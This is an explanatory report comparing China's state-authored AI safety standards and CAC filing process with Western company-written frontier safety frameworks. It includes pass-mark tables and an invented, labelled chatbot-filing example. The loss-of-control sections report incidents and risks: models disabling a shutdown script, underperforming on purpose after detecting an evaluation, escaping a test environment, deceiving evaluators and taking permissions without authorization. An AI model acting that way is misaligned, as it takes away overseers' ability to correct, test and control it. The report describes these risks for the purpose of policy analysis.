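# State-Authored Standards and Company-Authored Frameworks for Governing Frontier AI Risk

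## The two approaches and the institutions behind them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "general-purpose" for models that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as producing text, images or audio, and that developers often adapt to particular uses. Two approaches to the gravest risks from frontier models have developed since 2023. In China, regulators and a national standards committee write most of the duties that AI developers have to meet. In the United States, and partly in Europe, developers write their own safety policies, and the law mostly requires them to publish and follow them.

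A catastrophic risk is the risk of an event causing mass casualties or damage on the scale of a major disaster. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) set the minimum at dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. They note that this minimum is consistent with the most severe tier in China's natural disaster relief plan and with the definition in California's frontier AI law. Chinese and Californian officials therefore mean roughly the same thing by a catastrophe, although each statute sets its own threshold.

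### The dangers both sides name

Three dangers recur in Chinese and Western documents: weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks and loss of control.

A model could give someone with bad intentions the knowledge to build a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards because pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Tests of whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm are called dangerous capability evaluations.

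AI companies have already found criminals and state-linked groups using their tools in real, smaller-scale cyberattacks. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), a guidance document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, warns that an attacker can now mount a complex attack by giving instructions in ordinary language. It adds that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own using software tools, could in serious cases cause large network incidents with no warning.

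Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. In the extreme version that Zhang and colleagues describe, a system evades its creators, acquires resources and copies itself. The incidents on record are much smaller. TC260 cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to finish a task, that deliberately performed worse after detecting an evaluation, and that broke out of a test environment into real outside systems. Some of this can happen during internal deployment (a developer's use of a model inside the company), before there is any public product for a regulator to examine.

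Both approaches rely heavily on tests before release, so both are vulnerable to models that behave differently when tested. Bengio and colleagues note that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected.

The EU adds a fourth category, harmful manipulation of human behavior, but the lists are otherwise similar. China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 includes AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as matters for monitoring and prevention. The disagreement is mainly about who writes down what developers must do about the risks, and who checks that they do it.

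### The Chinese bodies

The most important regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, call the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. A company that wants to offer a generative AI service to the Chinese public must normally file it with the CAC and have the filing accepted before launch. For this filing (*bei'an*), the provider must complete a security assessment, which consists of tests and a report. The duty covers services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" (Library of Congress translation, 2023), which suggests that the regulator was concerned about AI's influence on public opinion and collective action. The CAC also approves and supervises online news, and its approach to AI reflects its experience of controlling information.

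The technical detail comes mostly from National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, or TC260, which drafts state standards. These are technical documents, issued by a government standards body, that set out what developers or providers should do. *National Information Security Standardization Technical Committee (TC260)*, an entry in the cyber policy database of UNIDIR, the UN disarmament research institute, dates the committee's founding to April 2002. TC260 formally belongs to the national standards administration, but in practice the CAC steers it. The agenda for the committee's spring session, published by SESEC (2026), a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, lists TC260's chairman, Wang Jingtao, as a deputy director of the CAC. By April 2026 the committee had published more than 400 national standards on subjects ranging from cryptography to personal data, according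 to SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026*. Its working group on AI security met for the first time only that spring.

China's State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) oversees standards in general, not just those for AI. The U.S. Commerce Department's *China Country Commercial Guide* explains that SAMR accredits the committees that draft national standards and coordinates the standards' development and release. SAMR still does part of this work under the name of the Standardization Administration of China (SAC), an agency it absorbed in 2018. In AI, SAMR handles procedure more than content. For example, it checks whether a proposed mandatory standard meets the legal definition of one, but leaves the drafting to the relevant ministry.

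The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) approaches AI as an industry to be built up. It writes sector standards in 28 industrial fields and can propose mandatory national standards in them, according to SESEC's *Who is who in the Chinese standardization*. Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026) reports that an MIIT vice minister gave that figure in August 2026. It covers the whole AI sector, not only safety.

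These bodies' roles overlap. The MIIT guides the China Electronics Standardization Institute, which serves as the secretariat of the CAC's committee, TC260. When the open-source agent OpenClaw spread through Chinese companies and local governments in early 2026, separate warnings about it came from the national computer emergency response center, which is under the CAC, and from the MIIT's vulnerability database.

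### The ranks of Chinese rules

What a Chinese document can require of a developer depends on its legal rank. China Justice Observer's *How Many Laws Are There in China?* explains that the National People's Congress and its Standing Committee pass laws, which rank below only the constitution. The State Council, the central government's cabinet, issues administrative regulations, which rank below laws. Individual departments issue measures and other rules, which rank below those regulations. Under the National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), a department may write rules only to implement a law or a State Council regulation, decision or order, so every CAC measure must be based on one of these.

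Standards belong to a separate system, which the National People's Congress' *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) governs. Mandatory national standards carry the prefix GB. The law reserves them for matters such as health, the safety of life and property, national security and the environment, and nobody may sell a product or provide a service that fails to meet one. Recommended national standards carry the prefix GB/T, and under the law the state only "encourages" their adoption. However, laws and regulations commonly refer to recommended standards, and the U.S. Commerce Department points out that such a reference makes a standard mandatory in effect.

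| Rank | Who issues it | Force | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Binding | Cybersecurity Law, with new language on AI since October 2025 |
| Departmental measure | CAC or another central department | Binding | Interim Measures for generative AI services, 2023 |
| GB standard | State Council, or a body it authorizes | Binding | Security standard for AI agents (a proposal as of spring 2026) |
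| GB/T standard | SAMR, on a technical committee's draft | Voluntary, unless a binding rule refers to it | GB/T 45654-2025, on the security of generative AI services |
| TC260 technical document | TC260 | Guidance | Emergency response guidelines for generative AI, 2025 |
| Framework | TC260, under CAC guidance | Non-binding | AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 to 2026 |

Catastrophic risk appears mostly in the least binding documents. The framework covers weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control at some length, but it is not binding. The binding Interim Measures require providers to show that their models uphold core socialist values, avoid discrimination, respect individual rights and are adequately transparent and reliable. GB/T 45654-2025 lists 31 risks, which Zhang and colleagues sort under content safety, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and service reliability.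 They conclude that Chinese measures so far mainly target content and security harms rather than catastrophes, but they think regulators could extend the system of pre-launch assessment.

However, Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn its framework into binding standards and regulatory tools much faster than the United States does with comparable guidance. One pending proposal, the draft GB standard for AI agents, includes human intervention in high-risk operations and an emergency shutdown, according to SESEC. Some participants have objected that the technology is too immature for binding rules.

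### The Western side in outline

The Western approach began in September 2023, when Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, published the first company safety framework, developed with the evaluation organization METR. A company safety framework is a developer's own written policy for testing its models for dangerous abilities and deciding what safeguards they need. It relies mainly on capability thresholds, which are specified levels of dangerous ability that trigger predetermined safeguards when a model reaches them.

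Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, gave the underlying promise its usual name, the "if-then commitment". The company promises that if a model can do X, it will have safeguard Y in place. According to Zhang and colleagues, Karnofsky argued that people who disagree about how soon the danger will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does. He also expected that voluntary frameworks could serve as prototypes for regulation.

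That second expectation has largely come true. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, twenty companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and by December 2025 twelve companies had published frameworks. Legislators have built on these frameworks. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in late 2025, require large developers to publish such a framework and act on it. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also commit to writing a framework, and developers can use the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

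### From company-written to state-written

These systems range from those a company writes and enforces itself to those the state writes and enforces. The voluntary frameworks of 2023 are at the company end. Each developer chose its own thresholds, judged whether its models had reached them, and faced mainly embarrassment if it broke its commitments.

California goes one step further toward state control. The developer still writes the substance of its framework, but it must publish and follow it, and the state can impose civil penalties. A single scale does not capture this division between writing and enforcement very well.

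The EU is further along, because part of the substance now comes from outside the company. The Code lists four risks that every signatory must address and calls for risk tiers defined by measurable capabilities, including at least one that current models have not reached. It leaves the rest to the developer. A provider may decline to sign, but it must show by other means that it meets the Act's obligations.

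China's approach is close to fully state-authored. Public bodies write the list of risks and set the numerical pass marks, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) decides whether a public-facing AI service may launch.

Both approaches mix state and company involvement to some degree. Companies help write the Chinese rules. Alibaba and Huawei are listed as contributors to the 2025 version of the framework, the state-owned operator China Mobile leads the drafting of the agent standard, and TC260's AI working group has 89 member organizations, including Microsoft's and Amazon's Chinese subsidiaries. Chinese companies also make voluntary commitments. In December 2024, seventeen of them, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a set of safety commitments under a state-backed industry alliance. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published a model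 framework for developers, with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. It closely resembles Western frameworks.

Chinese law also has a version of publish-and-follow. Under the Standardization Law, a company may write an enterprise standard, must announce its product's performance indicators, and is liable in civil law if the product falls short of the announced standard. Legislators wrote these rules for ordinary goods and services, but the legal idea is similar to California's.

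At the other end of the scale, companies write their own frameworks, but the state is also involved when a statute requires a company to publish one. A position on the scale doesn't determine how much protection people get. A state-written list that omits biological weapons may do less about them than a policy that a company follows. But a company can also rewrite its policy, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped a commitment to pause development if its safety measures proved inadequate.

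### Timeline

Zhang and colleagues give most of these dates, SESEC that of the AI working group, and Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) the last.

- August 2023: China's Interim Measures for generative AI services
- September 2023: Anthropic's first safety framework
- May 2024: Seoul commitments
- September 2024: China's AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0
- December 2024: Chinese companies' AI Safety Commitments
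- April 2025: GB/T 45654-2025
- July 2025: EU Code of Practice
- September 2025: Framework 2.0; signing of SB 53
- October 2025: amendment of China's Cybersecurity Law
- December 2025: signing of the RAISE Act
- January 1, 2026: SB 53 in force
- February 2026: revision of Anthropic's framework
- March 31 to April 3, 2026: launch of TC260's AI security working group
- September 14, 2026: Framework 3.0

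## How China's AI safety standards are drafted

A Chinese national standard starts as an entry in a work plan. A working group of TC260 takes up the project, and a team from several organizations writes a draft. The committee asks for comments, and the team revises the draft and submits it for approval. SAMR then publishes the standard as a numbered document. State bodies control the start and end of this process, but companies do much of the work in between, so the label "state-authored" is only partly accurate.

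### From work plan to publication

The *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* is the broadest plan for AI standards. It comes from the MIIT, the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission (the Communist Party body that also operates as the CAC) and other departments, and covers standards for AI technology itself and for its use in particular industries. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated it into English.

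In January 2025, TC260 published a narrower plan for safety, the AI Safety Standards System (V1.0). AI Safety in China, a newsletter by Concordia AI, describes it as a blueprint of the standards the committee planned to write in order to implement its AI Safety Governance Framework.

Once a project is on the plan, TC260 looks for drafters. In September 2025, ten days after the release of Framework 2.0, it issued an open call for organizations to help write a standard for classifying and grading AI risks, according to Sheehan and Singer. Large AI companies have the experts for such work and an interest in the outcome.

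The working groups meet during "standards weeks". The one in Kunming in September 2025 drew more than 900 Chinese participants and, by SESEC's count, over 30 foreign experts from international standards committees, including Americans, Germans and Britons.

GB/T 45654-2025, the standard on the security of generative AI services, illustrates how a text changes during drafting. A preliminary draft came out in October 2023, two months after the Interim Measures took effect. In early 2024, TC260 issued a revised text as its own technical document, which ranks below a national standard. CSET noted that this version added a clause requiring a security assessment of the supply chain for the hardware underlying the models. The committee then reworked the document into a draft national standard and invited comments. SAMR issued the final version on April 25, 2025, and it took effect on November 1,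 according to CSET's translation of the standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The text appeared on TC260's website only on June 30, so companies that had not followed the drafting had about four months to read it and comply.

CSET points out that the final version has much more detail than the draft on keeping personal information and unlicensed copyrighted works out of training data. These revisions improve the standard's coverage of harms that regulators had already chosen, but they have little to do with catastrophic risk. In its note on the draft, CSET described the main purpose as preventing content that the Communist Party finds objectionable.

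### Who writes the text

In *China's Approach to AI Standardisation*, a paper for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, Zhu (2024) found that only academic research institutes and private enterprises had drafted the national AI standards then in force. The government's standards institute, CESI, ran the committees' secretariats but depended on the private sector for the drafting. Zhu calls this arrangement "enterprise-led and state-guided". The state issues plans and sets up committees at the start, supports the drafters, later sets limits on their work, and finally adopts and publishes the standard. Foreign observers often assume that the Chinese government dictates standards and companies obey, which Zhu considers an oversimplification.

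Zhu's finding is useful background, but it dates from August 2024 and covers all kinds of AI standards, including those on topics like knowledge graphs and data labeling, where the state has little reason to insist on particular content. Research institutes are also not always separate from the state, since some of China's most influential ones belong to ministries.

For generative AI, Zhu's own evidence points to firmer state control. The five categories of risk in TC260's requirements came directly from the Interim Measures, which seven government departments had issued. The drafters didn't choose these categories, but they had to turn them into requirements and tests. In SAMR's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2025), the Chinese text of GB/T 45654, the requirements take up about five pages and the reference methods for assessment about thirteen. A company that helps write the assessment methods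 can't remove a category of risk, but it can affect how much work the tests involve.

Some recent standards name the companies involved. *网络安全技术 向未成年人提供生成式人工智能服务安全指引* (2025), the Cyber Security Association of China's (CSAC) guidelines on generative AI services for minors, credits Lenovo, NetEase's education business Youdao and the housing platform Beike, among many others. Two law firms and a newspaper also took part, and the document lists more than forty individual drafters. However, this is an association standard, so it is weaker evidence of how TC260 drafts national ones. It also builds on the state's work by incorporating GB/T 45654 by reference.

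The draft mandatory standard for AI agents is a better test, but Zhu's label doesn't quite fit it because China Mobile, the enterprise leading the drafting, is state-owned.

State influence is easier to see in the AI Safety Governance Framework. The CAC guided the work on the latest version. Xinhua names two of the bodies that TC260 brought in, the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own Data and Technical Support Center, but mentions companies only as a group. The framework's list of AI safety risks includes a complaint that "certain countries" use export controls and technological monopolies to cut off supplies of chips and software. This complaint brings Chinese foreign policy into a technical document, although Chinese companies that need the chips would be unlikely to object.

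The term "state-authored" correctly describes who chooses the subjects, names the harms and approves the result, but it is misleading about who writes the technical passages. For catastrophic risks, the choice of subjects matters most, because experts at a company can improve a test for biological weapons knowledge only if someone has decided to include one in the standard.

### The AI safety working group

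Until 2026, TC260 handled AI safety mainly in a special group for emerging technologies, which also covered quantum computing and other fields. On March 20, 2026, the committee announced a dedicated AI safety working group, WG9. AI Safety in China took this as a sign that the subject had become a higher priority and that national standards might come faster.

Companies take part in the group as members, but none of its five leaders comes from one. The chair, Zhou Bowen, directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The four vice-chairs come from the national computer emergency response center (CNCERT); an institute of the Ministry of Public Security; the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center; and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the MIIT.

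Zhou's appointment is interesting because the laboratory also co-wrote the Western-style model framework of 2025. At the group's first meeting, on March 31, Zhou called for anticipating frontier risks and exploring how countries could recognize each other's evaluation results.

The priorities that TC260 published for 2026 a few days later were more modest:

- classification and grading of AI applications by security risk
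- assessment of how mature an organization's AI security capabilities are
- services that imitate human interaction, such as companion chatbots
- safety of AI agents
- guardrails for AI systems
- data security and personal information

The list does not include weapons or, at least under that name, loss of control. Work on agents and guardrails could still cover part of loss of control, since a standard on agents may require that a person can interrupt them. The group can also draw on people who know how to test for the remaining risks. In February 2026 CAICT, where vice-chair Wei Kai works, added a "frontier safety" category to its own safety benchmark, covering deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous domains. No one is required to pass the benchmark, but a standard could use its tests.

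WG9 met again in Shanghai on May 12 and 13. Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026) reports that over 350 representatives of more than 200 organizations attended and discussed 16 proposed national standards. The group has 89 member organizations, so many of the organizations present were probably guests or new members. Interest in the drafting is clearly wide, but it is hard to judge how much an ordinary participant can change a draft. The smaller teams that write each text probably have more influence than the plenary.

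### Three versions of the framework

The AI Safety Governance Framework shows how Chinese officials and their advisers think about AI risks before they turn that thinking into rules. TC260 has released a new version each September since 2024, during the CAC's annual cybersecurity week. All three versions pair a list of risks with technical countermeasures and wider measures for government and industry.

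**Version 1.0** came out on September 9, 2024. SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) gives its purpose as implementing China's Global AI Governance Initiative and promoting consensus among governments, companies, research institutes and others. It divided risks into inherent risks, from flaws in the technology, and application risks, from its use. It already covered the gravest dangers. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* cites passages on malicious actors gaining access to knowledge of nuclear or biochemical weapons and on an extreme scenario in which AI develops self-awareness beyond human control. Geopolitechs compares this version to a "declaration" because it set out goals and principles more than procedures.

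**Version 2.0** followed on September 15, 2025. CNCERT organized the drafting, again with institutes and companies. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists a third category of risk, derivative risks, among the main changes. These are the effects of widespread AI use on society and the environment, such as job losses and energy demand. Geopolitechs counts three categories in version 1.0 too, because that version already covered some of these topics. The drafters also introduced a scheme for grading risks and arranged their safety advice by stage of an AI system's life, from development to use.

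Version 2.0 was much more specific about weapons. Sheehan and Singer quote its warning about losing control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. They consider it perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgment that AI training inevitably takes in knowledge with both civilian and military uses. The drafters worried that terrorists could obtain such knowledge through models that look up documents while answering. One of their remedies was to exclude sensitive material in these fields from training data, which can limit what a model learns in training but doesn't affect which documents it retrieves later.

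On loss of control, Version 2.0 proposes that humans keep the final decision at critical stages, with circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. It also warns that criminals could more easily make malicious models from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Its only countermeasure is to strengthen the assessment of how security flaws spread from one model to others. Sheehan and Singer find this unsatisfying. Their criticism seems right, because an assessment that finds a model dangerous can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

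**Version 3.0**, dated September 14, 2026, was written largely in response to AI agents. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, explains in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that agents' actions in virtual space now have real-world effects. TC260 sorts agent risks into four groups: misuse of identities and permissions, errors in reasoning and planning, compromised tools, and corrupted or stolen memory. The longest of the three appendices is a framework for managing these risks.

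In version 1.0, TC260 treated loss of control mostly as a remote scenario about self-awareness. In 3.0, it lists several components of loss of control among the ordinary defects of present models: acquiring permissions and outside resources without authorization, deceiving evaluators, hiding real abilities and refusing users' instructions. None of these requires self-awareness. The section on cyberattacks describes a similar case, in which an agent decides by itself to attack another system to complete a legitimate task. TC260 still treats a general escape from human control as a derivative risk, in the same category as damage to social structures and ethical norms.

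The preface to 3.0 also discusses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own capabilities and use those gains to improve further. The drafters state that AI already shows a "self-accelerating trend" (English wording quoted in Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, 2026), and that people need to watch whether its speed and direction will exceed human foresight and control. Researchers at American AI companies have a similar concern. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported on the day of the release that warnings from Anthropic researchers had drawn attention in China, where policymakers were already preparing for some of the same risks.

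But not everyone in Chinese industry is alarmed. Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, which helped with version 2.0, has wondered whether Chinese AI is advanced enough to encounter the risks that American developers debate. According to Thorbecke, he suggested that Chinese developers might have to speed up before they could "feel the risks". If other companies in the working groups agree, they have little reason to press for standards on self-improvement soon.

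### Catastrophic risk and closed models in version 3.0

In its opening statement of principles, TC260, the state's main standards committee in this area, calls for actively studying shared norms for dealing with catastrophic AI risks. The call is one clause in a long sentence that also makes promoting AI innovation the "first priority", and the sentence doesn't assign the study to anyone or set a date for it. Elsewhere in the principles, TC260 asks for timely measures against risks to human survival and development, and for international consensus on preventing loss of control, which suggests that the drafters have in mind norms that other countries would share.

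TC260 also criticizes closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service. It argues that vendors design these models' safety mechanisms alone and centrally, that the rules are opaque, that outsiders can hardly audit them and users cannot adjust them, and that the mechanisms are poor at telling one context from another.

The complaint concerns the safeguards built into a model, but the objection to leaving safety to the vendor also applies to the written policies in which a company sets its capability thresholds. Even after reading what a developer has promised in a published framework, outsiders may be unable to check whether the safeguards work.

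Chinese developers also have some commercial interest in this argument, since many of the leading ones release open-weight models while their American counterparts keep their best models closed. The Straits Times notes that Chinese developers promote openness partly because security teams can inspect and modify the models. To its credit, TC260 acknowledges directly afterwards that people can also remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safety mechanisms, and that nobody can send a repair to every copy. This second problem is probably more serious for catastrophic misuse, since the vendor of a closed model can at least fix a flaw everywhere once an audit finds it.

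### From framework to standards

The framework is not binding, but Wen calls version 3.0 a benchmark that regulators may follow when overseeing AI products, and adds that companies can win users' trust by adopting its advice. According to Geopolitechs, the framework is also useful to the CAC, which has not rushed to issue new binding rules since those on generative AI and instead keeps its influence through TC260's yearly updates.

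Foreign readers disagree about the intended audience. Thorbecke infers from the English text of version 3.0 that TC260 was addressing the West. But the two earlier versions also had official English translations, and Sheehan and Singer concluded that 2.0 was mainly for Chinese regulators, standards bodies and developers. Their best evidence is the standards work that followed each version. TC260 published its blueprint for standards four months after version 1.0, and by October 2025 some of the planned standards, on labeling AI-generated content, were already in effect. The risk grading in version 2.0 led to the call for drafters ten days later, and risk grading then headed the list of priorities for 2026.

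The framework is less reliable for predicting when a risk will get a standard. It has included weapons since 2024, but they were not among the 2026 priorities. Labeling and grading moved quickly, perhaps because regulators already wanted those standards and drafters knew how to write them. Agent standards have had a similar advantage since OpenClaw spread in early 2026. TC260 responded with a draft practice guide on installing, configuring, using and removing the software. Work on a national standard for agent security was also under way months before version 3.0 of the framework appeared.

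## How a recommended Chinese standard becomes binding

GB/T 45654-2025, the standard on the security of generative AI services, is voluntary on paper. But the CAC has to accept a public chatbot's filing before launch, and the standard describes what an acceptable service looks like. It gets its force in five steps:

1. The Interim Measures, which are binding, require a security assessment and a filing for public services that can shape opinion.
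2. The Measures do not define what counts as passing the assessment.
3. The standard fills this gap with a list of risks, tests and pass marks.
4. The CAC's provincial and central offices use the standard as a reference when they review a filing.
5. If a service falls short, the office does not accept the filing, and the provider has to fix the service and try again.

In practice, most of these steps are looser than they look in a list.

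### Article 17 and the missing pass mark

The first step rests on Article 17 of the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which requires the assessment to follow "relevant state provisions" and the filing to follow an older regulation on recommendation algorithms. The Measures do not cover companies and laboratories that do not serve the mainland public. Article 17 does not list tests, set a pass rate or name a standard. Its reference to state provisions left the content of the assessment open, and TC260 then specified that content.

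The filing procedure borrowed from the older regulation fits generative AI poorly. Under it, a provider files within ten working days after starting its service, so the regulator learns about the service but does not approve it. For generative AI, the CAC has built a heavier procedure that takes place before launch. Bit Wise's ChinaTalk article *sb 1047 with socialist characteristics* drew on interviews in spring 2024 with Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through this procedure. The lawyers said the original algorithm filing is largely a formality, while in the newer "large model" filing, which runs in parallel, officials test the model themselves, sometimes over several rounds. The published rules barely described the newer system, and one lawyer said, "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later."

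*Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a guide by lawyers at the Chinese firm Fangda Partners, still describes a "dual filing" requirement, with an algorithm filing at the central CAC and a generative AI filing at the provincial office. Chinese practice is therefore stricter than the wording of Article 17. The standard depends on that practice, because providers would have much less reason to meet it without a review before launch.

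### From technical document to national standard

TC260 first connected the tests to the filing in its technical document of February 2024, which CSET translated into English as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). Providers that filed were supposed to assess their service by the methods in the document's ninth chapter, either themselves or through an outside assessor, and submit the report. For each provision, the report had to state whether the service conformed, did not conform, or fell outside the provision, and give evidence. For a self-assessment, at least three people had to sign: the company's legal representative, the person in charge of the assessment, and the person in charge of the legal part.

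A provider could admit that it did not meet a requirement, then either show that another measure achieved the same safety effect or describe its progress and its plan to meet the requirement later. The overall conclusion of such a report was that the service partially met the requirements. TC260 did not specify whether the CAC should accept a filing with that conclusion.

The 2025 national standard ranks higher, but its wording is in some ways softer. In CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), a translation of the final text, the introduction describes the standard as supporting filing work, and the direct instruction to filers is gone. The drafters moved most of the numerical tests to an appendix marked "for reference" and gave the same label to the list of risks, which had been normative in 2024. The body of the standard keeps two of the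 main pass marks, a 5 percent limit on illegal or unhealthy content in any data source and a 90 percent pass rate for the model's output.

This softening probably makes little difference to a company preparing a filing. The 90 percent rule refers to the appendices for both the risks and the test method, so nobody can check the number without them.

TC260 dropped some requirements altogether, including the supply-chain assessment for chips and software that it had added in early 2024. It also dropped a fixed rule for suspending users who enter prohibited content three times in a row or five times in a day, and providers now choose the number themselves. The committee also removed a paragraph that had no accompanying test. That paragraph urged providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people or copy itself, and to watch for AI's use in creating biological or chemical weapons.

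### The 31 risks and the tests

The 31 risks fall into the five groups that come from Article 4 of the Interim Measures.

| Group | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Content that violates core socialist values | 8 | Inciting subversion or separatism, promoting terrorism, obscenity, false and harmful information |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age, occupation or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets, unfair competition |
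| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Endangering health, misusing a likeness, defamation, invading privacy |
| Failure to meet the needs of specific services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in fields such as medicine and finance |

Training data has to be largely free of the first 29 risks. The model's answers have to be largely free of all 31. The main tests, as translated by CSET, are these:

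| What the provider tests or prepares | Minimum size | Pass mark or upkeep |
|---|---|---|
| Each data source, before and after collection | A random sample of unspecified size | At most 5% illegal or unhealthy content |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items for each type of data (text, images, audio, video) | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of each type of data | At least 98% acceptable |
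| List of blocked keywords | 10,000, with 200 for each risk in the first group and 100 for each in the second | Weekly update |
| Bank of questions for testing answers | 2,000, with 50 for each risk in the first two groups and 20 for each of the others | Monthly update |
| Answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions from the bank | At least 90% acceptable |
| Answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions from the bank | At least 90% acceptable |
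| Questions the model should refuse | Bank of 500, sample of 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | Bank of 500, sample of 300 | At most 5% refused |

The quotas reflect the drafters' priorities. The minimums for individual risks add up to 2,500 keywords, of which 1,600 concern the eight risks under core socialist values. In the question bank, the minimums add up to 1,130 questions, of which 850 fall in the first two groups. Providers can distribute the rest as they choose.

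A chatbot could easily refuse 95 percent of forbidden questions by refusing everything that sounds political. To prevent this, the second test's question bank must include questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs that the model should answer. A provider therefore has to train its model to discuss sensitive subjects in an acceptable way, which is harder than blocking them.

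The 90 percent pass rate allows 100 bad answers in 1,000, but it applies to the model's original output, before any filter has removed or replaced an answer, so users should see fewer bad answers than testers do. The sample is also large enough that most models clearly below 90 percent would fail. A model that gives acceptable answers 88 percent of the time would pass at most about 3 percent of such tests.

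The bigger weakness is that the provider writes its own question bank and judges the answers. Some guidance is for sale. The China Media Project, a group that researches Chinese media, describes a set of sample questions that one of the main drafting bodies helped to write and that was on the market as a supplement to the standard. According to these samples, advocating for human rights can threaten state power, and talk of Taiwan's democratization undermines national unity. A provider probably learns more from them about what reviewers expect than it does from the percentages. (Nothing in the quotas requires a question about a model's dangerous abilities.)

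### One chatbot from self-assessment to filing number

Suppose Lantian, a company in Guangzhou, has built a text chatbot for the public. The company and its results are invented, but the procedure below follows Guangzhou's official filing guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, and the pass marks come from the standard.

Lantian starts with the easier algorithm filing, which it completes online by submitting a letter of commitment, a self-assessment and a public description of the algorithm. It also asks the provincial CAC office for the generative AI filing form. Then it begins its internal tests.

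One of Lantian's planned data sources is a discussion forum. In a sample of 2,000 posts, 130 (6.5 percent) contain illegal or unhealthy content. The limit is 5 percent, so Lantian drops the forum. Its remaining sources supply 20 million documents. Staff read 4,000 of them and reject 112, and the 97.2 percent pass rate is high enough. A software check of 2 million documents, the required 10 percent, finds problems in 50,000, so the pass rate is 97.5 percent, just below the required 98 percent. Lantian filters the documents again and passes with 98.5 percent, with 30,000 problem documents in a new sample.

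Lantian compiles 12,000 keywords, a bank of 2,400 questions for testing answers, and two refusal banks of 600 questions each. Staff find 74 unacceptable answers among 1,000, and a classifier finds 88 among another 1,000. The shares of acceptable answers, 92.6 and 91.2 percent, are both above the required minimum.

The refusal tests cause more trouble. The model refuses only 279 of 300 forbidden questions, or 93 percent, and it needs to refuse at least 285. Lantian trains it to be more careful, and it then refuses 291. But it now also refuses 21 of 300 harmless questions, which is above the limit of 15. A third version refuses 288 forbidden questions and 12 harmless ones, so it passes both tests. Because the model has changed, Lantian also repeats the tests of its answers.

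The company now submits its file to the province. The file includes the security assessment report, the service agreement, the privacy policy, the rules for people who label data, the blocked keywords and the test questions. The company also supplies two kinds of test account, one with the extra content filters and one without, so reviewers can see what the underlying model does as well as what a customer would see.

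Provincial reviewers read the documents and test the model. The number of questions they ask is not public, but suppose they put 200 to the unfiltered version and object to 26 of the answers. Even though the model passed Lantian's own tests, Lantian has to adjust it to address the reviewers' comments and resubmit it. Once the provincial reviewers are satisfied, they send the file to the central CAC, which reviews the documents again and does its own technical review. If Lantian passes, it receives a filing number. If it fails at this stage, it has to start the filing again.

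The wait can be short for a product approval. gmt8press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) reports that the average in Beijing fell to two months, which officials there credited to one-on-one guidance for companies. In Beijing, 216 models had completed the procedure by late February 2026, and offices with less experience may take longer.

Lantian can now launch, but it must display the model's name and filing number. It updates the keywords every week and the question banks every month, and must repeat its internal safety assessment after an important update to the model. If it adds image generation, it needs a manual check of at least 4,000 training images, a software check of a tenth of them, and test questions that cover images. Article 17 also provides for changing or canceling a filing. In November 2026, for example, Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案*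 (2026) carried a related headline that Apple's generative AI service had completed filing for use on tablets and laptops.

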